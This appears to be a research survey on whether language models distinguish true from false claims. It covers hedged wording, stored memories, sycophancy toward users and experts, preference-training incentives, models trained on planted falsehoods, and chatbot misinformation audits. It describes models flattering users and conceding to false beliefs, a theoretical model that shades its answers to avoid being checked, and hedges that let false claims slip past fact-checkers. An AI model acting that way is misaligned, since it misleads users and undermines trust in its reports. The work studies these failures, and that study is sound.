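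The models no longer called the statement false in about 25% of cases. The rate was similar for most kinds of hedge but rose to about 50% for phrases such as "It is believed that...".

Many of these changes may be correct. As the researchers point out, "The earth is flat" is false, but "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true. They deliberately don't specify a right answer for hedged statements. They counted any response other than "false" as a change, including responses that only repeated the question. The study included no true statements, so we don't know whether hedging would also make models less likely to label true statements as true.

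The result still shows why confidence can have opposite effects depending on the model's task. A hedged statement claims less, so it is harder to call false, but it also gives less reason to act on it. A model that only labels statements may therefore let a hedged falsehood through, while a model that has to make a decision may give it little weight. This is a practical problem for fact-checking systems, since someone could keep a false claim from being flagged by adding "it is believed that".

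### Hearsay in stored memories

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examines decisions based on hedged and unhedged claims. Many AI assistants have a memory that lets them use information from earlier conversations. Instead of keeping every word, the memory software often has a language model extract short "facts". Kwon found that this step can remove signs of doubt, turning a user's casual or second-hand remark into a flat statement that the assistant later treats as established.

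This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the assistant. If a user's remark was true at the time but has since become outdated, the stored version may not show how old it is. The two memory products that Kwon tested corrected the stored fact when the user mentioned the change in the same conversation, but kept the old one when nobody mentioned it.

Kwon also tested wording separately, by giving five models the same false statement directly in different forms and asking them to make decisions that depended on it. The models consistently acted on the statement when it was stated without a hedge. Most hedges, such as "probably", made them much less likely to do so, but most of the models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion. Naming a source, whether an ordinary user or an official record, generally made little difference.

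This is the clearest evidence that wording can matter more than the source, but it doesn't show that confident wording overrides what a model knows, because the statements concerned invented people and situations about which the model had no other information. Relying less on "probably" than on a flat statement is also sensible, because people usually hedge when they are less sure. The mistake happens earlier, when the memory software removes a hedge that the speaker had good reason to include, so the model responds sensibly to more confidence than the speaker expressed.

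Kwon built the scenarios by hand, so the paper's rates apply to those scenarios and are weak evidence of how often this happens to real users.

### Trusted players in Werewolf

Models increasingly exchange messages with other models that may have reasons to mislead them. Yang and colleagues studied this with Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly wolves and the villagers try to identify them through discussion. Language models played 200 seven-player games, and the researchers collected 1,224 messages from these games in which one player suspected or accused another.

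They then gave an observing model on the villagers' side the history of a game up to one of these messages. The model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). It then read the message and reported how far its view of each player had shifted, also from −3 to +3. The researchers tested 40 configurations of open models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters.

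The table shows the average shift in suspicion towards the accused player, depending on what the observer thought of the accuser beforehand:

| Observer's view of the accuser | Accuser was a villager | Accuser was a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Once the models trusted a player, they gave that player's accusations about the same weight whether the player was an honest villager or a wolf. This resembles low truth discernment, but the table sorts accusations by the accuser's team, not by whether they were true, and a villager can sincerely accuse an innocent player.

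The equal shifts for trusted players are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem. If a model has mistaken a wolf for a villager, it has no obvious reason to treat the wolf's accusation differently from a villager's. The error is trusting the wolf, and the models could sometimes avoid it, since they were more suspicious of real wolves than of villagers before reading the message. Yang and colleagues criticise the models for not considering that a trusted accuser might be mistaken or lying, but we can't tell whether a shift of about one point was too large without knowing how often such accusations were correct.

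Accusations from distrusted players are better evidence of a failure, because the models had already identified a reason to doubt them. On average, the models still became slightly more suspicious of the accused. Models with at least 30 billion parameters did better. When a distrusted wolf accused someone, they became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the wolf (0.47).

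Stronger wording went with larger increases in suspicion. Direct accusations from villagers raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.49 for messages that only expressed suspicion. For messages from wolves, the figures were 0.74 and 0.30. But these were different messages from different points in the games. Players may have made direct accusations when they had better arguments, so we can't attribute the whole difference to confident wording.

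### Confidence, authority or any assertion?

Models can give up a correct answer even when the false claim is worded plainly. The basic prompt in Learn2Discern states only that a website "said" the answer was some number, with no emphasis, argument or claim of expertise. Across all the paper's prompts, models abandoned 28% of their correct answers when the claim was false. A tendency to accept plain assertions is therefore better established than any special deference to confident ones. It could also explain some results that people attribute to confidence. For example, the false recommendations in the discharge notes were plain statements like the genuine ones around them.

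The effect of authority depends on how a model learns that a source deserves trust. Models responded strongly to trust they had formed during a game of Werewolf, but hardly at all to the reputations of real news sites. Kwon's official record added little to a flat assertion, and the senior clinician added about three points. This evidence doesn't support the claim that models defer to authority in general.

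Stating a claim flatly instead of hedging it had a large effect in Kwon's results when the model had to act on the claim and knew nothing else about the subject. The medium-certainty scores from Bhalla and Gligorić suggest an effect in the same direction for opinions. There is weaker evidence that making a flat claim emphatic, for example by adding "I'm certain", has a further effect. This effect was often small, varied between models, and was reversed in Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions.

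None of these experiments on wording compared true and false claims on questions whose answers the models already knew, so they don't show whether confidence affects truth discernment. If confident wording increases a model's acceptance of true and false claims equally, it lowers the model's threshold for accepting claims without changing its sensitivity to whether they are true. It would reduce sensitivity only if it increased acceptance of false claims more than true ones, which could happen if models already accept most true claims regardless of wording.

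## Deference to what the user asserts

Often the claim in a prompt is the user's own opinion. Someone might ask how many counties New York State has and add "I think it's 72", and a chatbot that would otherwise answer 62 might agree. This is called factual sycophancy. Flattery and excessive support for a user's moral views are other kinds of sycophancy. They may have different causes, since Shapira and colleagues reduced factual sycophancy in two small models without consistently reducing the other kinds.

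There are two main explanations for why models defer to what users assert. The approval explanation is that training has rewarded models for pleasing users, so they go along with what the user seems to want. The information explanation is that a model treats the user's statement as evidence about the answer and gives it too much weight. If the approval explanation is right, a false claim should sway the model most when the user believes it and will see the answer. If the information explanation is right, the claim should also sway the model when it comes from someone else, and more so when that person seems more likely to be right.

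### How training could reward agreement

In the last stage of training, developers usually train a chatbot on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself.

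Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ changes from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how strongly the training pursues it. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers all score one point higher than corrections. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model now agrees about 40% of the time. A model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%.

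The researchers tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and corrections more common on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less likely to agree with a user's mistake, depending on the question.

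Human ratings show only a weak preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable of the two answers 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

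The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, it ranged from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters can reasonably reward agreement with correct users, but a reward model could learn from this that agreement is good in general.

In the best-known real case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. This supports the approval explanation for sycophancy in general, but it is weaker evidence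 about factual sycophancy because OpenAI's account concerns flattery and emotional validation more than false claims.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) offers an economic theory in which a company benefits from a sycophantic model even though nobody rewards agreement. In this theory, the user doesn't know whether the model is as accurate on her topic as the company advertises, and the company wants her to think it is. The company decides in advance how the model will turn its estimate into an answer.

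Suppose the user expects a figure of 50 and the model's evidence points to 60. A model with weak evidence might give that evidence a weight of 30% and answer 53, while a model as accurate as advertised might give it a weight of 97% and answer 59.7. Answers further from 50 therefore look more accurate, so the weaker model benefits from exaggerating. If the user never checks, the weaker model does best by multiplying its distance from 50 by about 1.8 and answering 55.4. If she checks every answer, the best multiplier falls to about 1.06, still a slight exaggeration.

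The result changes if users mostly check answers that surprise them. Checks tend to expose the weaker model, so it does better by keeping its answers close to what the user expects. In one example with the same two weights, the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to 25% for a very surprising one. The best policy then shifts about 85% of the model's answers towards the user's view.

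The theory identifies an incentive, but it doesn't show that any company trains its models this way. Cheng and Reshidi assume a pattern of checking instead of measuring one. They also assume that the user and the model start from the same, well-founded expectation, which fits poorly when the user has a misconception that the model could recognise.

### The same wrong answer from different sources

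Shapira and colleagues tested the information explanation in October 2026 on two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna). They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. To make the claim plausible, they used the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored highest. They then kept the claim the same and changed who made it:

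- **The user** believes that this is the answer.
- **A third party**, such as a friend of the user, thought so.
- **An expert**, such as a professor who teaches the subject, says so.
- **A reference work**, such as a standard textbook, gives this answer.
- **A lookup tool** returns this answer when the model calls it.

The models adopted wrong answers from all of these sources, but far more often from credible outside sources than from the user. The lookup tool was particularly influential. For most models, a wrong answer had nearly as much influence when the user merely reported that a tool had returned it, so receiving the answer directly from the tool explains only part of the tool's influence.

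These results show that wanting to agree with the user isn't the only reason models give up correct answers. It may still be one reason, because the user's unsupported belief had more effect than a third party's. But that difference could also arise if the models treat a friend's second-hand opinion as weaker evidence.

The researchers also told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed sources with higher stated accuracy more often, as they should if they treat claims as evidence. It is harder to say whether they followed them too often, because that depends partly on which wrong answers a source tends to give. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 95% and a tempting wrong one 3%. A source that is right 90% of the time then picks the tempting option. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the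 nine wrong options, the tempting option's probability rises to about 71% by Bayes' rule, and the model should switch. If half of the source's errors fall on that option, its probability rises to only about 36%, and the model should keep its answer.

In another experiment, the user backed one wrong option and an outside source backed a different one. When models changed their answers, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, often by a large margin. This suggests that agreeing with the user does not take priority over everything else. However, the comparison leaves out cases where the model kept its original answer, and a user who mentions that a professor disagrees may be inviting correction.

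### Who will see the answer

If a model agrees with users to please them, it should agree less when the user won't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

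This could have happened because the models ignored the information about the audience, so the researchers added a points game. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience. The researchers used this game and a set of comprehension questions to confirm that the models understood the audience condition and could act on it.

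The experiment makes it unlikely that these models were adjusting their factual answers to suit whoever was watching. But training could still have taught them a habit of agreeing regardless of audience. Cheng and Reshidi's theory would also predict no difference between the conditions, because the company fixes the model's policy in advance. In both conditions, the model was also told that only correctness counted. Users don't normally say this, and it could have weakened any effect of approval.

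Some other results fit the approval explanation better. Shapira and colleagues gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, prompts in which the user only wished for a wrong answer, such as "I'd be pleased if you said [wrong answer]". A wish isn't evidence that an answer is true, but Llama gave in 57.7% of the time and Qwen 73.6%. With the study's main prompts, in which users stated a wrong belief or doubted the right answer, the rates were 57.4% and 51.3%. The models might have treated some wishes, such as "Please let it be", as instructions. The researchers also didn't report this test for the four newer models.

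Personal information has a similar effect. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, even though such a profile is mostly irrelevant to whether the claim is true. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised agreement, so the models weren't simply tailoring their answers to the user.

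In the two small models, deference to users and deference to other sources seem to partly share a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues selected the 1,000 weights (numerical parameters) whose removal they expected to reduce sycophancy most without disturbing other behaviour. Setting these to zero made the models defer less to users, but also less to credible sources, even when those sources were right. The researchers then selected weights again using only claims from credible sources. This new set shared 30% of its weights with the original set in Qwen and 39% in Llama, compared with about 1% for weights they selected for factual recall. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours share some of their important weights but far from all.

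### Does uncertainty separate the explanations?

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the explanations by measuring how sure models were. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see whether the answer varied, then suggested a new wrong option. Models switched 10–29% of the time on average, depending on the subject, when they had always given the same answer, and 30–40% of the time when their answers had varied.

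Guo and colleagues call switching by a consistent model "pure sycophancy" and treat the increase in switching under uncertainty as a separate effect. They compare this distinction to the one between conforming to avoid conflict and conforming because others may know better.

The division is not entirely clean. In the basic prompt, the model was asked to consider another option but not told that the user believed it, so even a consistent model may have switched for reasons other than approval. Guo and colleagues also argue that sycophancy from training alone wouldn't depend on uncertainty. But the equation from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia implies that it would, because preference training has little effect on a model that already almost never agrees with the false claim. The information explanation also predicts more switching under uncertainty, so this finding doesn't distinguish between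 the two explanations.

### Stated and remembered reliability

The strong effect of credible sources seems to contradict Learn2Discern, in which a news site's reliability had almost no effect on how much models updated. The results most likely differ because the prompts supplied different information. A phrase such as "peer-reviewed reference" or "90% accuracy rate" indicates how reliable the source is. A website's name helps only if the model recalls the site's reputation and applies it, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found weaknesses in both steps.

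Learn2Discern also used older models and asked for numerical answers, while Shapira and colleagues used newer models and multiple-choice questions. A direct test would attribute the same claim to the same website, with and without a statement of how often the site is right.

If this explanation is correct, models are sensitive to descriptions of reliability that anyone can write. The prompts in these experiments contained made-up endorsements of wrong answers from a professor or textbook. Someone could just as easily label a misleading web page as peer-reviewed.

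### Users who claim expertise

Users' claims about their expertise had much less effect in an earlier study. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions and told them that the user believed a randomly chosen wrong option was correct. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. When users also described themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts, the rate changed by no more than 4.4% for any model.

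The 63.7% covers all questions, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. A model guessing at random among the four options would agree 25% of the time, so the figure is about 39 points above chance. Three of the seven models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) were base models without preference training, yet they agreed at least 46.6% of the time. Preference training therefore can't be the only cause, although a base model may simply be repeating a letter it has just seen.

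Later studies found larger effects of expertise, but the expert was usually someone other than the user. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, added a hint to medical exam questions saying that a person of a given rank favoured a wrong answer. A first-year medical student had almost no effect, and the effect grew with rank. When the person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. (The paper gives a starting accuracy of about 60%, but also says that it used only questions the models had answered correctly, so the size of the fall is unclear.)

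Llama 3.1 8B, which was in both studies, hardly responded to the user's own expertise but responded strongly to a third party's medical rank. Whether the expert was the user or a third party isn't the only possible reason for this difference. The medical study put the hint after the question, while Wang and colleagues put it before, and medical ranks may be more meaningful to a model than "beginner" or "advanced".

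Guo and colleagues likewise found that models generally switched answers more often when the prompt cited an attending physician or senior economists. The researchers call this the user's perceived expertise, but the prompt attributed the suggestion to other people. Expert endorsement made GPT-5.4 switch more often mainly when it was unsure.

Cheng and Reshidi cite a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which users claimed expertise, and models accepted their wrong answers more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. The study shows that deference varies by subject, but not how much the claim of expertise added. The experiments on the four newer models didn't test users' own credentials, so the small effect that Wang and colleagues found may not hold for current models.

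### Separating deference from new evidence

Users often give reasons for their beliefs, and a model that changes its answer in response to a good reason isn't being sycophantic. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, June 2026) introduces a measure of deference, also called the Pander Score, that is meant to exclude such changes.

The researchers took 349 claims and had language models write 32 prompts about each, some sounding convinced, others sceptical. After a model responded, other models acting as judges estimated the probability that the prompt seemed to give the claim ($v$) and the probability that the response seemed to give it ($c$). For each claim $p$, the researchers fitted a line:

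$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = a_p + b_p \ln\frac{v}{1-v} + \epsilon$$

The intercept $a_p$ reflects how likely the model finds the claim in general, and the slope $b_p$ measures how far its responses follow the user. The Pander Score is the average slope times 100. With a score of 20, raising the user's apparent belief from 50% to 90% moves a response that would have put the claim's probability at 50% to about 61%.

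Botas and colleagues took three precautions to keep new evidence out of the prompts. They chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, told the models writing the prompts not to include new evidence, and removed any prompt in which either of two judges found some. One judge flagged only 0.6% of prompts and the other only 1.5%. They rarely agreed on which ones, so the screening may have missed some evidence, but probably not much.

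These precautions exclude arguments and new facts, but they can't exclude whatever information the user's belief itself carries. A model might therefore get a positive score because it favors answers that please the user or because it treats the user's opinion as evidence.

The researchers scored ordinary conversation separately from instructions, such as a request to write a report that takes the claim for granted. They kept only instructions for which the judges thought the truth of the claim clearly mattered. These are the scores for six leading models as of August 2026:

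| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models in the study scored higher on instructions. Similarly, Davide and Collovà's small model accepted many more falsehoods when a question presupposed them. Models can avoid this without refusing the task. When one user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health statistic, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the number, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated one.

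The ranking of models is more reliable than the exact scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, a gap as large as many of those between models.

The Pander Score also rises as much when a model moves towards a user's true belief as when it moves towards a false one, and Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well. A low score is therefore evidence that a model's answers are independent of the user's opinion, but truth discernment also requires a model to change its answer when the user's claim would improve it.

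## From an accepted claim to repeated misinformation

A model that accepts false claims too easily could pass them on to everyone who uses it. The argument that this happens has three steps: false claims reach the model, it adopts them because it can't distinguish them from true ones, and it repeats them to users without a warning.

Misinformation is repeated only if all of these steps occur, so the overall risk is the product of their probabilities. Suppose that, on some news topic, a false claim reaches a chatbot in 60% of conversations, the chatbot adopts it in half of those, and it gives no warning in 80% of the cases where it adopts the claim. Users receive the falsehood without a warning in 24% of conversations (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). The result would also be 24% if the claim reached the chatbot in 30% of conversations and the chatbot always adopted it, with the same warning rate. Truth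 discernment affects only the middle step, but audits of real chatbots mostly measure the overall percentage.

### Falsehoods learned in training

False claims can reach a model through its training documents, web pages its search software retrieves, or the user's question. Outsiders rarely know which documents a commercial model learned from, so the best evidence on training comes from models that researchers deliberately trained on falsehoods.

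Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, did this with eight open models of 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters. They continued each model's training on text that included 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models received true statements in the same places. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the true and false capitals as the next words of a sentence about the country. The models trained on falsehoods preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. (This is a choice between two named cities, so it doesn't show how often a model would write the false one.)

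The falsehoods had much less effect on decisions. In a guessing game with eight cities, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the city that best matched the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the control models' answers.

The game's rules account for part of this gap. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false one normally wins only if at least three of those answers favour it, so occasional errors usually don't change the result. But the effect was also fairly weak on single questions, where the smallest model favoured the false capital's side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for truthfully trained versions. Training a model to end a sentence with "Berlin" evidently doesn't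 teach it everything that would follow if Berlin were the capital of France.

Counting only picks of the false capital also underestimates the damage. Overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, although picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Other errors can occur when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, because the combination can point to a third city.

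Retraining on true statements corrected the models' direct answers better than their decisions. In one experiment, retrained models again preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time but won only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Control models with the same retraining won 88.4%. This result comes from three runs of a single model. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had originally appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them.

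Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires presented the arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

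Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a fact-checker who searched for it would have missed the other eight. The wording mattered more than the number. When the researchers used the correct number, 24, but kept the phrase "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers still asserted the arrests.

A false training document gives the model a wrong prior. Better truth discernment couldn't prevent that, though it would help the model later accept a correction from a web page. The false text was also concentrated. The bushfire posts made up 1.76% of the added training text, presumably a far larger share than any single rumour has in a commercial model's data.

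### Falsehoods found by search

A chatbot with web search can pick up a falsehood within days of its first appearance, and some propagandists seem to rely on this. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that the Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. Leading chatbots repeated the network's claims or failed to respond 24% of the time in NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots also sometimes mistook Russian imitations of established publications for the originals.

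Falsehoods on reputable sites are a harder problem. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a claim from the June 2025 Israel-Iran war that flight data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The data showed no such flight, and the airline publicly denied it. When NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the claim six days after it appeared, six repeated it as fact.

However, Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au had both carried the story, and NewsGuard scores them 75 and 100 out of 100 for trustworthiness. A chatbot that was excellent at judging sources might therefore have repeated the claim too. NewsGuard settled the matter partly by emailing the flight-tracking company, which a chatbot that only searches the web can't do. Still, five chatbots did not repeat the claim, and the denial was publicly available.

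Search can also miss accurate reports, and then even perfect discernment doesn't help. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on news from six regions. Nine of the ten sites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although only one of the regional news services behind the questions publishes in English. This may be one reason chatbots do worse in some other languages. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-responses as failures.

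### NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt

The user's question is the most direct route, because a false claim in the question always reaches the model. NewsGuard's regular audits combine this route with web search. In each edition, its analysts choose ten false claims spreading online and ask every chatbot about each claim in three ways, which NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes:

- **Innocent** prompts ask about the claim neutrally.
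- **Leading** prompts assume that it is true and ask for details.
- **Malign actor** prompts try to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards.

This gives 30 responses per chatbot. The analysts classify each one as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim with only a caveat counts as misinformation.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard audited 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but its public summary does not include a rate.

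These percentages are hard to interpret as measures of discernment because a third of the prompts ask for misinformation. A chatbot that answered every innocent and leading question correctly but wrote propaganda whenever someone asked for it would score 33%, close to the average for August 2025. NewsGuard defends the leading and malign prompts by saying that real users behave this way. That is a good reason to include them in a test of harm, but a chatbot that complies with a malign prompt may still be able to recognise the claim as false.

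NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells data to AI companies and cites the 35% figure to promote its own chatbot.

### The fall in refusals

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Independent evidence also suggests that refusals were common in 2024. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about that year's British general election, while ChatGPT generally answered.

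A chatbot that declines a prompt can't repeat the false claim in it, so fewer refusals can raise the rate of false answers even if the chatbot's judgement stays the same. The table therefore also gives false answers as a share of the prompts that chatbots answered. The last column and the share of debunks in the two August audits are calculated from the published figures.

| NewsGuard audit | False | No answer | Debunked | False, as a share of answers |
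|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35% between the two Augusts, much less than the rise from 18% to 35% among all prompts. Even this smaller rise may not reflect worse judgement. If chatbots would have given false answers to 55% of the prompts they declined in 2024, the end of refusals would explain the whole rise. That rate is about twice the rate for the prompts they did answer, but it isn't implausible, since companies presumably made chatbots decline the topics on which they were most likely to go wrong.

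The rate of debunks also rose, by 14 percentage points, while the rate of false answers rose by 17. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the combined rate of false answers and refusals fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved that year therefore depends on how much more harm a false answer does than a refusal.

The rates also swing from month to month. Each audit has only ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot repeats in response to all three prompts raises the false rate by ten percentage points. The rate went from 28% to 20% to 35% in three consecutive months of 2025, which suggests it depends heavily on which claims are chosen. August 2024 may have been a good month, since MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives 90 false answers out of 300 for the first edition. Counting only the prompts that chatbots answered, the first edition's false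 rate was higher than August 2025's.

Differences between individual chatbots are uncertain for the same reason. Euronews (2025) reports that the false rate in August 2025 ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. That gap probably reflects a real difference, but Gemini's 17% is only two more false responses than Claude's 10%. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated nearly half of the false claims a year later.

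### Foreign propaganda in chatbots and search summaries

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, by the American broadcaster NPR, reports a more favourable result. NewsGuard gave NPR 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. In July 2026, they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with internet access.

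On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all the chatbots corrected the premise.

NPR counted a response as a debunk if it began with an accurate answer or challenge, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It classed responses that did only some of these as "muddled" and those that did none as complete failures.

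The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did worse. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the queries, so its result is based on at most 14 summaries.

NPR also compared these tools with ordinary search results. It counted a page of results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often.

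The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as such sites appeared in the search results. If the chatbots had similar pages to work from, their lower failure rate suggests that they weighed the pages instead of just repeating them. This is some of the best evidence for discernment in deployed chatbots, but it is indirect. Citations don't show everything a chatbot retrieved, and the chatbot may have run several searches where the search engine ran one.

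Claude was more likely to cite state-aligned sources in its failures than in its debunks. Those sources may have misled it, or there may have been little else to find about the narratives it failed on. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper cited by NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

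Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the failed responses included useful context and links. Bing no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft. If NPR repeated its test, these refusals would probably lower Bing's failure rate without any improvement in its judgement.

### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in August 2026 on a trial that began in February. Before and after publishing a fact check, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim. In the first five months, they identified 39 major errors.

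Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from this number. One entry in its list can also cover several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane, which counts as one error.

Of the 33 errors that Full Fact found before publishing its articles, 27 concern where a picture or video came from. In one case, Grok mistook a clip of a fire in Glasgow for one of an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts linked to social media posts and didn't include the image or video files. A model that can't open a link has to guess, and a wrong guess would be very weak evidence of how it weighs claims.

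Full Fact also used the companies' developer interfaces, where models may behave differently from the consumer apps. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted it, so more accurate coverage was probably available by then.

In the second round of questions, all the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture rejected it after the fact check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected their answers about two other stories. The earlier errors may therefore have come more from a lack of evidence than from poor judgement. But two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II space mission, after the fact check was published, either because their searches missed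 the article or because they gave it too little weight.

Some corrections might have happened without a fact check, since chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, and Full Fact had no comparison group of unchecked claims. The chatbots' errors included rejecting genuine material as well as accepting false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and kept doing so after the fact check.

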